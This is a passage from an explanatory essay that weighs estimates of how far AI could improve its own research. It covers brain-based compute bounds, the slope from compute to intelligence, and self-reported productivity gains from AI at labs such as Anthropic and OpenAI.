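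Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the bound directly. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one a second. AI developers get the best results with about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. If brains followed the same rule, a learner with a better balance of size and data could use 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation to match a brain. After adding other possible improvements, they put the bound 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the AI that automates research.

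The estimate for one of those improvements relies on a link between compute and IQ like the one between brain size and IQ. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning would add about 30 IQ points. Combining the best human genes might add 100 points, which would then match the gain from a tenfold increase in computation. The estimate from brain size is 61 points per tenfold increase, so matching the same 100 points would take about 40 times the computation. A weaker link between size and intelligence therefore implies more room for better algorithms.

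Smith's replies don't depend on AI being much more intelligent than people. Companies can run as many copies of an AI as their chips allow. AI could also collect the small tricks that workers know but can't write down, such as those the German company Zeiss uses to make its nearly perfect mirrors. And it might control systems that follow patterns too complicated for anyone to state, as it already does with language. If he is right, AI could transform the economy even if the ability slope is very shallow.

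In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. A slope of 1.2 SDs per OOM is consistent with his last point, because each further SD takes almost seven times as much compute as the one before. But output can still grow quickly if each SD multiplies it. His first point is the reason *r* has a threshold, and Davidson and Houlden's own estimates imply about a 40% chance that progress slows from the start.

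### Is AI already speeding up its own research?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of people or the amount of compute. Their answer depends on three quantities:

1. How fast algorithms improve compared with research effort. They estimate that both grow about threefold a year, for a ratio of 1.
2. How much a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises AI's capability. By their estimate, it adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
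3. How much each of those points raises research productivity.

Acceleration sustains itself if a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes research more than ten times as productive. A tenfold improvement corresponds to 15 points, so each point must raise productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a tenfold improvement makes research only about four times as productive, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though they think it is getting stronger.

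The result is sensitive to the first quantity. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the requirement would fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI says that the share of its research compute running coding AI grew 100-fold in six months of 2026, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. The requirement would then rise unless algorithms have sped up to match.

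In Greenblatt's projection, the mix of copies and speed multiplies AI labour by 3.75 for each OOM of better software. Suppose AI does all the research and each SD of taste multiplies its value by 1.55. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, research becomes about 6 times as productive, which is short of the 10 needed for acceleration to sustain itself. At 3 SDs per OOM, it becomes about 14 times as productive, which is enough. But if compute and labour are equally important, the figures drop to about 3 and 7, so even the slope from brains, 3 SDs per OOM, isn't enough.

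The evidence that AI helps researchers comes mostly from the companies and workers themselves. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a factor of about 4 for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before Claude Code, and each person produces eight times as much.

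OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. According to Willison (2026), spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, mostly after late July. He guesses that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These self-reported figures show that researchers use AI far more than they used to, but lines of code and dollars of computing are inputs to research. An engineer who produces eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model helps.

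Some of the present gains may also be easy ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several researchers think AI is taking only the low-hanging fruit. They also show how such progress can stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training becomes only about twice as efficient overall, and further work on the same step adds almost nothing. AI progress could then accelerate for a while and slow down again until AI learned to improve the other step.

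Their basic calculation treats capability as one number, as the brain-size argument does. They also consider using two numbers, one for the narrow skills that improve algorithms and one for the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow skills to speed up its own research, so research could accelerate even if economic growth did not.
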